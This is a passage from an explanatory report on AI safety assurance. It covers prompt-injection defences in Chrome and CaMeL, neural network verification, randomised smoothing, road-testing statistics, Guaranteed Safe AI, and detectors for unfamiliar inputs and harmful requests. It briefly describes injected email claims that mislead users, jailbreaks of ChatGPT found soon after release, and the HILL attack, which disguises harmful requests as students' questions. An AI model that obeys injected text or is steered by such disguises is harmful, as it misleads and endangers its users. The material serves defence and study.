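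Google has adopted part of the idea in its Chrome browser. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the actions the browser's agent proposes and can veto them. Google says the critic is partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, and receives only information about the proposed action, not the web page. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, however, Chrome's planning model reads web pages directly, and Google calls it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. The critic is also a model, so its final judgement lacks the certainty of a fixed rule.

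OpenAI's Lockdown Mode offers more limited protection. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as an optional setting for people at higher risk. It restricts the network requests an attacker could use to extract private data. By June 2026, OpenAI was rolling it out to eligible personal accounts, including free ones, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by Willison (2026). On the same page, OpenAI warns that text injected into an uploaded file or a saved web page can still make an answer less accurate.

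CaMeL has this limitation too. If an email falsely claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, the reading model may repeat the claim in a summary. The summary can reach the user without breaking any policy, because showing users their own email is harmless in itself. The user may then believe the claim and send money to the wrong account themselves.

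## Can safe behaviour on unseen inputs be proved before deployment?

The LLMbda theorem covers the ordinary software around a language model, not the model's own answers. Proving properties of a trained model is harder, and developers can offer three quite different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example of a claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | No tiny change to this photograph alters the network's label | The tiny changes are the ones that matter, and the proof software has no bugs |
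| Proof about a whole system | The robot is never moving when it touches a person | A correct mathematical description of the robot, its sensors and the people nearby |
| Statistics from testing | With 95% confidence, the car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Future conditions resemble those of the test |

The guarantee of conformal prediction is statistical too.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

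Most proofs about models deal with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The change can be too small for a person to see. One of the best defences is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate such inputs and train the model to handle them. But Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, note that adversarial training gives no formal guarantee, so a different attack may still work.

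Nobody can try every alteration to a picture. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. If each value can change by up to two in either direction, there are 5³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

The property to prove is *local robustness*. A model f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

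f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

These inputs form a "ball" around x. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value.

### Checking a whole range of inputs at once

*Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to prove local robustness. The software passes a range of inputs through the network and works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could produce.

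A hypothetical obstacle detector has two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and one neuron, which calculates max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The car brakes if the result is above 0.9. With readings of 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 1.3, so the car brakes. Each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 |
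| Neuron's output | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The lowest possible output is above 0.9, so the car brakes for every pair of readings in the range, and one short calculation has covered infinitely many inputs. If the errors could reach 0.2, the lowest output would be 0.7. The readings that produce it, 0.6 and 0.5, are a counterexample because the car would not brake.

In larger networks the ranges become too wide. Suppose two neurons each pass on the same input, which lies between 1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both values coming from the same input, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. The method can therefore fail to prove a true claim, though any claim it does prove should be correct.

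Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, narrow the ranges by tracking how values depend on one another. They also use *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller cases. Splitting the input range above in half narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier can also treat each neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, but a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a hard problem can take far too long.

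### What verifiers can prove now

The best recent measurements come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One long-standing test in the competition uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, describing the state of the aircraft. Some of the first checks on these networks took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

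Proofs are much harder for images. The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that a verifier proves will keep that label under every allowed change. Kaulen trained the networks below in a way that makes proofs easier. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and slightly larger images than CIFAR-10.

| Image set | Largest change to each colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
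|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Networks trained for the guarantee are less accurate than those trained only for accuracy, which label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Some images go uncertified because the verifier is too slow, not because the network is fragile. On a wider version of the network in the first row, certified accuracy was 60.3%, but the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3% of the images.

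The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. But on a harder set of 200 checks of two small vision transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than VGG-16. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200, but the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test was badly suited to exposing a false proof.

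Verifiers can have bugs. In the main competition, even α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, researchers can instead prove properties of a vote among the network's answers to noisy copies of an image. In this method, called *randomised smoothing*, software adds random noise to each copy, uses the network to label them all, and takes the most common label as the result. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't depend on the network's size or structure.

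Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. The vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from considering the worst-case effect of changing an image. Altering the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. However the network labels the possible images, the winning label's share can't fall below Φ(1.28 − r/σ). This lower bound is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, where another label could tie with it.

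This assumes that all the remaining votes go to one rival. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains, a larger radius is available if the runner-up's probability q is known to be smaller:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

With q at 0.05, the radius in the example rises to 0.73.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. The resulting guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and takes many runs of the network to produce. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies of a single image.

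A larger σ makes larger radii possible, but the added noise hides more of the picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which introduced this form of the method, found that accuracy falls as a result. Later researchers put a second network, called a denoiser, in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The theorem still holds because the two networks together count as a single classifier. But Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and so produces pictures unlike the clean photographs the classifier was trained on. The defence itself therefore causes a covariate shift, and they had to train the classifier on badly denoised pictures to recover some of the lost accuracy.

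Published results depend heavily on the method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several on CIFAR-10 using ℓ1 distance, the total size of the changes to an image's pixel values. An established method from 2020 certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. The paper reports 86.1% and 81.0% for its own method. But that method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so its certificates are only as reliable as the approximation, and the two sets of figures may not be equally strong guarantees.

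### Why a small ball covers few surprises

An attacker could reach a radius of 0.64 by brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by only about three steps out of 255. In a VGG-16 input, which has 150,528 values, less than half a step per value would be enough. Fog, a new camera or an overturned lorry changes an image by far more than this.

One test in the competition replaces arbitrary pixel changes with real movements of a camera indoors. The best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties. The movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so even this result is little evidence of how a system would behave when a robot turns a corner.

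A certificate shows only that small changes to an input won't change its label, not that the label is correct. If a network trained to recognise only cats and dogs labels a picture of a rabbit as a cat, the software may certify that the network will give every slightly altered version of the picture the same label.

Larger regions would help, but someone has to define them. Engineers can describe every position of two aircraft with a few numbers, so the proofs about ACAS Xu cover situations that nobody recorded. No one can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and a definition that did so might make a trained network unnecessary for detecting pedestrians.

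Local robustness is still useful against an attacker who can make only small changes, but it is a much narrower property than safety on unfamiliar inputs.

### How much testing would be enough?

Testing needs no definition of a pedestrian. As with rare events missing from a dataset, the chance that a failure with probability p never appears in n independent trials is about e^−np. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p once that chance drops to 5%:

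e^−np = 0.05, so n = 3.0/p

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive

3.0 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, if the car was about as safe as a human driver. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to match the human injury rate.

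A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover 275 million miles in six months, but those cars would be on public roads, so most of the evidence would come after deployment. The same rule requires 3 billion flight hours for the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

The result also applies only to conditions like those of the test. The argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Miles driven in Arizona sunshine are poor evidence about driving in Boston snow, and a major software update may make the earlier miles irrelevant. Deploying the system can also change the conditions it faces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving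 cars once they get used to them.

Engineers can reduce testing by combining parts that fail independently. If a camera system and a radar system are independent in this way, and each misses an obstacle at most once in 10,000 trials, both will miss it at most once in 100 million. Confirming each system's rate takes about 30,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million. This method doesn't work if the same situations cause both systems to miss obstacles.

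### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems, especially against attackers. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an approach in which developers provide a proof or a numerical limit on risk for the whole system. It has three components:

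- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model

For example, the specification for a warehouse robot might be that it must have stopped before it touches anyone. In the world model, the robot moves at up to 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², and people walk at up to 2 m/s. At full speed, the robot needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop, and a person can walk 1.2 metres towards it in that time. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot meets the specification if it always brakes when someone is within 1.55 metres.

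This proof covers every route a person might take, including ones nobody has seen. It doesn't depend on how the robot chooses where to go, so a neural network could make that choice, provided simple software controls the brakes. (A later section discusses such backup controllers.) But if someone runs at 5 m/s, the robot needs 3.35 metres, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every person, which is hard to guarantee if they rely on a trained network.

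Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but a system that deals with the public or the economy would probably need a learned world model. They acknowledge that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Using a learned model would therefore move the problem of unfamiliar inputs from the AI system to the world model.

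One reply is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, that is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Finding ε is the harder problem, because nobody has a record of how often the model is wrong in a new situation, and measuring a very small ε brings back the testing problem above. The paper suggests keeping a range of plausible models instead of one, and allowing for every way a person might behave instead of predicting what they will do. Both make a proof safer, but a robot may rarely move if it has to allow for everyone suddenly running.

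Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an accurate world model must be possible, because an AI system could reliably carry out a dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. This argument is plausible for deliberate takeovers, but accidents can happen without a reliable plan. Also, an accurate model inside an AI system would not necessarily be one that people could read and check.

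Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Somebody can then ask whether people ever run in the warehouse, and the robot can detect when they do. The assumptions behind testing are easier to overlook.

Specifying safe behaviour may be the greater obstacle for general-purpose systems. A collision is easy to define, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

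The approach now works at small scale. The 2026 competition included 12 checks on *safety certificates*, networks that mark out a set of states from which a controlled machine should never reach a dangerous one. The checks covered every state within fixed limits, not just those near known examples. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In another test, two verifiers settled all 80 checks on the stability of a simulated drone.

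These systems have between two and six variables. The drone's world model is also a small neural network, trained to imitate a drone's movements, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. The competition is evidence that verifiers can handle learned controllers together with a simple world model, but it provides no evidence about a world model for a general-purpose assistant.

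### Certifying a learned component

Regulators need evidence they can accept for a real product, and a proof will rarely cover the whole product. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) presents an early framework that combines evidence from design with checks during operation. The example is a network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre of a runway and which way it is pointing.

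The design should make the network store those two quantities separately from irrelevant details, such as the time of day and the particular runway. Engineers can test this by checking that exactly one internal variable predicts each quantity, and that none of these variables predicts the irrelevant details. If the network passes, a change of runway should be less likely to disturb its estimate. During operation, the system should report its uncertainty and flag unfamiliar images.

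Valentin also proposed removing some combinations of features from the training data and testing the network on them. For example, the network might be trained on images of runway A by day and night, and of runway B only by day, then tested on runway B at night. He asks whether such an image should count as out-of-distribution if the network handles it well. Most of this evidence is experimental, so his framework mainly organises tests rather than replacing them with proofs.

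By then, regulators had published plans and guidance. In a 2020 roadmap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) envisaged approving pilot-assistance systems by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its first guidance on machine learning, in 2021, covered only its lowest level of automation and called for assurance of the data and the learning process, explanations of the system's behaviour, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration published an experimental evaluation of a network for camera-based landing. For roads, eleven companies agreed in 2019 on twelve principles, including a defined operational design domain, handover to the driver and recording of data.

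Aviation researchers have since taken up formal proof. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on it in 2023. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and with checks on whether the estimate rises or falls as it should when sensor readings change. In 2026, seven verifiers settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

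## How can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A proof or a road test covers only the conditions it assumed, so a system in use also needs a way to notice inputs outside those conditions. The usual way is to give each input a score for unfamiliarity. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, start from a formal definition. An input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution gives it a probability density p(x) below some small number ε:

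p(x) < ε

Nobody knows the probability density p(x) of familiar photographs or emails, but a score can still work if it generally rises as p(x) falls. Engineers score familiar examples kept out of training and choose a threshold that most of them, typically 95%, stay below. The detector then flags any input that scores above the threshold. Engineers can set the threshold without unfamiliar examples, but they need some to measure how many the detector catches.

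### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |

With a threshold of 6, the detector flags the images that scored 7, 8, 9 and 10. It catches three of the five unfamiliar images, so its recall is 60%. It also flags one of the five familiar ones, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

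AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one unfamiliar and one familiar image, in which the unfamiliar image scores higher. The unfamiliar images that scored 4 and 5 each outscore three familiar images, those that scored 7 and 8 each outscore four, and the one that scored 10 outscores all five. That is 19 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76.

Researchers also report a "false positive rate at 95%", which can mean two opposite things. Hofmann and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of safe requests a detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones.

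### Confidence and energy

The cheapest scores use numbers that a classifier already produces. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the classifier's highest confidence, known as the *maximum softmax probability*. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the unfamiliarity score is

1 − (largest of e^z₁, …, e^z_K) / (e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

Low confidence in every class can signal that an input is unfamiliar. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs should not assign high confidence to either class when given a picture of a rabbit. This method fails when a network assigns high confidence to an input far from its training data, as ReLU networks can.

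The *energy* score also takes account of how large the logits are:

energy = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

Suppose one image has logits of 8 and 5, and another has logits of 3 and 0. The classifier is 95% confident about both because the gap between the logits is 3 in each case. Their energies are −8.05 and −3.05, and the second image counts as less familiar because its energy is higher. Large logits suggest that the network detected strong signs of a class it was trained on.

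The energy score isn't always the better choice. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which maximum softmax probability did best overall, though no score was best for every dataset and model.

### Mahalanobis distance

Another approach measures how far an input is from the training data. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so engineers usually use the network's *features*, the numbers it calculates just before its final answer. Familiar inputs form a cloud in the space of these features, and the cloud is usually wider in some directions than in others. *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this:

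d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the input's list of features and μ is the average list for the training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

With two unrelated features, the formula divides each squared difference from the mean by that feature's variance. Suppose both means are 0, the first feature has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Points A and B are both 3 units from the mean, in different directions.

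| Point | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis d² | Share of familiar points at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 3 | 3²/9 + 0²/1 = 1 | 61% |
| B = (0, 3) | 3 | 0²/9 + 3²/1 = 9 | 1% |

If the cloud follows a bell curve in both directions, 95% of familiar points have a d² below 5.99. With that threshold, the detector flags B and accepts A.

The adjustment can make a large difference. When Ganguly and colleagues separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones, the AUROC was 0.73 with ordinary distance and 0.94 with Mahalanobis distance.

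The method needs enough training examples to estimate Σ, which has about a million entries for a network with 1,024 features. It also assumes that the cloud is roughly bell-shaped. Engineers can fit a separate cloud to each class, or avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples, but the nearest-example method requires them to store those examples and search them for every new input.

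### Likelihood and disagreement

Some detectors use a generative model, which learns to imitate the training data and can estimate how probable a new input is. For text, the usual measure is *perplexity*, which depends on the probability the model gave to each of the T tokens in a sequence:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A language model already calculates these probabilities when it generates text, so the score takes little extra computation. For images, engineers have to train a separate generative model, and some of these models give high probabilities to unfamiliar images.

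A further approach is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. If M models give an X-ray probabilities of pneumonia p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄, their disagreement is the variance

[ (p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)² ] / M

If two models both give a probability of 50%, their disagreement is 0, and the X-ray may be ambiguous. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.25. The training data evidently wasn't enough to determine how to read such an X-ray, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

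Ensembles make use of underspecification, but copies that learned the same shortcut can all agree on a wrong answer. Five models also take about five times as much computing as one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles suitable for testing and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation.

### Training with sample outliers

Engineers can also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In *outlier exposure*, they use a large and varied collection of other data to stand in for whatever the system might meet. Hofmann and colleagues train their detector to minimise, in simplified form,

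average of d² on familiar examples + λ × average of −log(1 − e^−d²) on outliers

where d² is the detector's own distance score and λ sets the importance of the outliers. An outlier at a d² of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.35, while one at a d² of 3 adds only 0.05, so training pushes the outliers away from the familiar data.

Suitable outliers can be hard to find. A factory, for example, can record hours of healthy machinery, but faults are rare. Engineers sometimes generate outliers with image models instead. The choice of outliers determines the detector's boundary, and Hofmann and colleagues warn that this boundary may be wrong for the inputs the system later receives.

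### What changes for language models

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, and there is no fixed list of correct answers, so low confidence doesn't always mean that the input is unfamiliar. For example, an article can have many good summaries, so a model may give several next words similar probabilities even when the article is of a familiar kind.

Hofmann and colleagues tested perplexity as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, using a model trained to summarise BBC news. It had an average AUROC of only 0.64 for detecting text from other sources, and 0.42, worse than chance, for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It did better in translation (0.72), where the original sentence leaves less choice of words than in summarising. Unfamiliar articles can cause errors in such models. Earlier researchers found that one trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All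 images are copyrighted".

A different problem with distance scores is that averaging features can hide what is unusual about a text. A language model calculates a list of features for each token, and a detector has to combine each text's lists to compare texts of different lengths. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose familiar texts have two tokens, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have two tokens, with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

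AP-OOD uses *attention pooling*, a weighted average in which the detector learns which tokens matter. It learns a direction w and gives each token with features z a weight proportional to

e^(β w·z)

where w·z measures how far the token lies in that direction, and β controls how strongly the detector favours such tokens. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, and weights of 98.2% and 1.8%. Their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens both have a value of 0, so their average is 0, and the detector can now separate the two texts. The full method adds up squared differences of this kind over many learned directions.

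The table shows how many unfamiliar texts each detector accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. None of the detectors had trained on outliers.

| Unfamiliar texts | Best earlier method | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising: average over other news, Reddit posts and chats | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Summarising: CNN and *Daily Mail* articles only | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| English-to-French translation: average over eight collections | 77.1% | 70.4% |

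The improvement in summarising is large, but the translation detector still missed most unfamiliar texts. Some of those texts were news and discussions close to the training data, which are harder to detect. Hofmann and colleagues also say that success on a few chosen collections may not show how well a detector handles the many others it was never tested on.

### Using the same scores to find wrong answers

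Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each step of writing as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. They can then measure how close the model came to choosing a different token. The model's last layer has a list of weights for each token, which it combines with the current features to get the token's logit. The distance to an alternative is

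(chosen token's logit − alternative's logit) / length of the difference between their weight lists

This distance is how far the features would have to move before the alternative had the higher logit. If the logits differ by 2 and the difference between the weight lists has length 4, the distance is 0.5. One of their detectors divides each distance by how far the features are from the training average, then averages the results over the most likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. Language models' training data is often secret and too large to average, so the researchers instead measure from the point where all the logits are as equal as possible.

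In this evaluation, any incorrect answer counted as a hallucination. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the detector's AUROC was 0.69 on commonsense questions, compared with 0.63 for perplexity, and 0.76 on school mathematics, compared with 0.70. The detector needed no training and only one answer per question, and it added less than 3% to the time to generate each token. Its advantage could shrink when answers were only a few tokens long.

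These scores are still modest, as were the assessors' scores on new benchmarks. The detector also looks for mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs, so it may flag an error in an ordinary sum and accept a correct answer to a strange question.

### Keeping an assistant to its subject

Shaheen and Mendelson use *sparse autoencoders* to keep a deployed system within its intended scope. These networks translate a language model's internal activity into a small number of active features from a list of about 16,000. People can often interpret these features, for example as "terms related to acquisitions and financial transactions".

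For each in-scope text, the researchers record the ten strongest features in each layer of the model, after removing very common ones. They then count how often feature i in one layer occurs with feature j in the next. From these counts they estimate the probability P(j | i), and a new text's score is the average of

−log P(j | i)

over its pairs of active features and over the layers. A transition with a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, while one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6. A text that activates features in unusual combinations therefore gets a high score.

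The researchers compared this with a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a text is under a copy of the model fine-tuned on in-scope texts than under the original model. The table gives AUROC scores for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model.

| In-scope texts | Out-of-scope texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One section of a news collection | Its other three sections | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
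| Online newsgroup posts | Film reviews and other very different texts | 0.92 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Requests of 150 specific kinds | Other requests | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Feature transitions worked better for separating news topics, without fine-tuning. They did badly on the 150 kinds of request, probably because the features were too coarse to tell them apart. Some apparent errors in the news test were reasonable. For example, a detector trained on business news accepted an article about Intel's profits that was labelled as science and technology. The decoded features showed that the detector had treated the article as financial news.

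### Learning only what safe use looks like

Most *guard models*, classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe, learn from examples of harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues instead train their detector, T3, only on safe requests, and it flags anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. If this worked, developers wouldn't have to collect examples of each new attack.

In the paper's title, "typical" is a technical term for the region where most of the data lie, which can be far from the most probable point. Suppose a text has 1,024 independent features, each following a standard bell curve. The most probable point is the mean, but about 90% of texts lie between 30.8 and 33.2 units from it and almost none lie close to it, so a text at the mean would be highly unusual. Ganguly and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 safe texts closely matched this pattern.

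T3 uses three existing models to convert each request into lists of numbers. For each model, it takes four measurements of how close the request is to about 40,000 safe ones. One of these is whether the request is as close to any safe request as that safe request's own neighbours are. A statistical model then learns which combinations of the 12 measurements are typical of safe requests.

The table shows how many safe requests a detector wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the harmful texts. For T3, the table shows the result from the better of two versions on each test.

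| Harmful texts | T3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval: offensive social-media posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson: hateful and offensive posts | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| AdvBench: direct harmful instructions | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench: varied harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest: plainly worded harmful requests | 81.4% | 73.8% |

On the first two tests, the paper's headline result compares T3 with a guard model that flagged 75.2% and 61.7% of safe requests. Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, did much better than that model, so T3's lead is smaller than the headline result suggests.

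A larger problem is that the safe and harmful examples came from different sources. The safe ones came from collections of instructions for chatbots, and the harmful ones from each test's own collection. A detector could therefore do well on the first two tests by distinguishing instructions from social-media posts, much as the pneumonia model distinguished one hospital from another. T3's good result on AdvBench is stronger evidence, because those texts are also instructions. But on HarmBench and XSTest, which also consist of requests, T3 would have flagged most safe texts.

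### Are attacks unfamiliar by definition?

An attack on a language model can be written in ordinary language, as when a fraudster makes a request in the same words a manager would use. Ganguly and colleagues claim that attacks are OOD "by definition" because they must deviate from natural language, but only some do, such as those that add strings of apparently random characters to a request.

The claim confuses two meanings of OOD. Harmful requests as a group come from a different distribution than safe ones, but this doesn't make every harmful request improbable among safe ones. The paper's mathematics allows for this overlap. If a share α of harmful requests falls in regions that safe requests never occupy, the remaining 1 − α falls among the safe ones. With α at 60%, 40% of harmful requests would fall in familiar regions.

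Harmful and harmless requests can even have identical wording. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask which common medicines are dangerous together. Any detector that sees only the question must give both the same score, so it would need information about the person or the context to treat them differently. T3 might also flag a harmless request because it is unusual, such as one for a poem in a rare dialect.

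Ganguly and colleagues offer some evidence that attacks can be detected even when they sound ordinary. The HILL attack rewrites harmful requests as students' questions, and T3 detected these with an AUROC of 0.98. A stricter test would compare them with real students' questions about the same chemistry. In another experiment, the researchers tested pairs of chatbot answers that people had marked as better or worse, often with only slight differences in wording, and no method did much better than chance. The researchers attribute this to toxic content among the supposedly safe answers and recommend adding a system that reasons about intent for borderline cases.

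### Where detectors enter a system's life

Detection can help both before a system enters service and while it operates. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to start with a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated recall. Engineers must also design the rest of the system to respond to an alarm.

When engineers prepare the training data, detectors can find examples that don't belong, such as pictures from outside the operational design domain (ODD) or with the wrong label. Cleaning the data also helps the detectors themselves. Hodge and colleagues cite a study of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance, and many methods couldn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong.

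During testing, a detector can reveal gaps in the training data. If it flags many images of snow-covered signs, and the system's operational design domain (ODD) includes snow, the engineers need more such images. If they can't get them, they can narrow the ODD. They can also consider how often the detector raises alarms, and how accurate those alarms are, when deciding whether to release the system.

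Engineers need to watch for both sudden and gradual changes while a system is running. The lights in a warehouse may go out suddenly, leaving a robot in the dark, while the crops around a farm robot grow over weeks. Each image of the crops may be too ordinary to flag on its own, so a monitor also has to compare recent inputs as a group with the training data. Some systems also look ahead, such as one for ships that predicts the vessel's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar.

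Inputs can also look normal while the system's actions have unfamiliar effects. If a car's tyres lose grip, the road looks the same but the car takes longer to stop. A monitor can detect this by comparing the result of each action with a learned model's prediction.

Hodge and colleagues recommend several monitors because different problems need different responses. A car may be able to read a blurred sign once it gets closer, but getting closer won't help it interpret a completely new sign. If engineers retrain the model to recognise the new sign, they may also have to update the detector and the safety case, because the detector's standard for what is familiar was based on the old data.

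## How well does detection work, and what does it miss?

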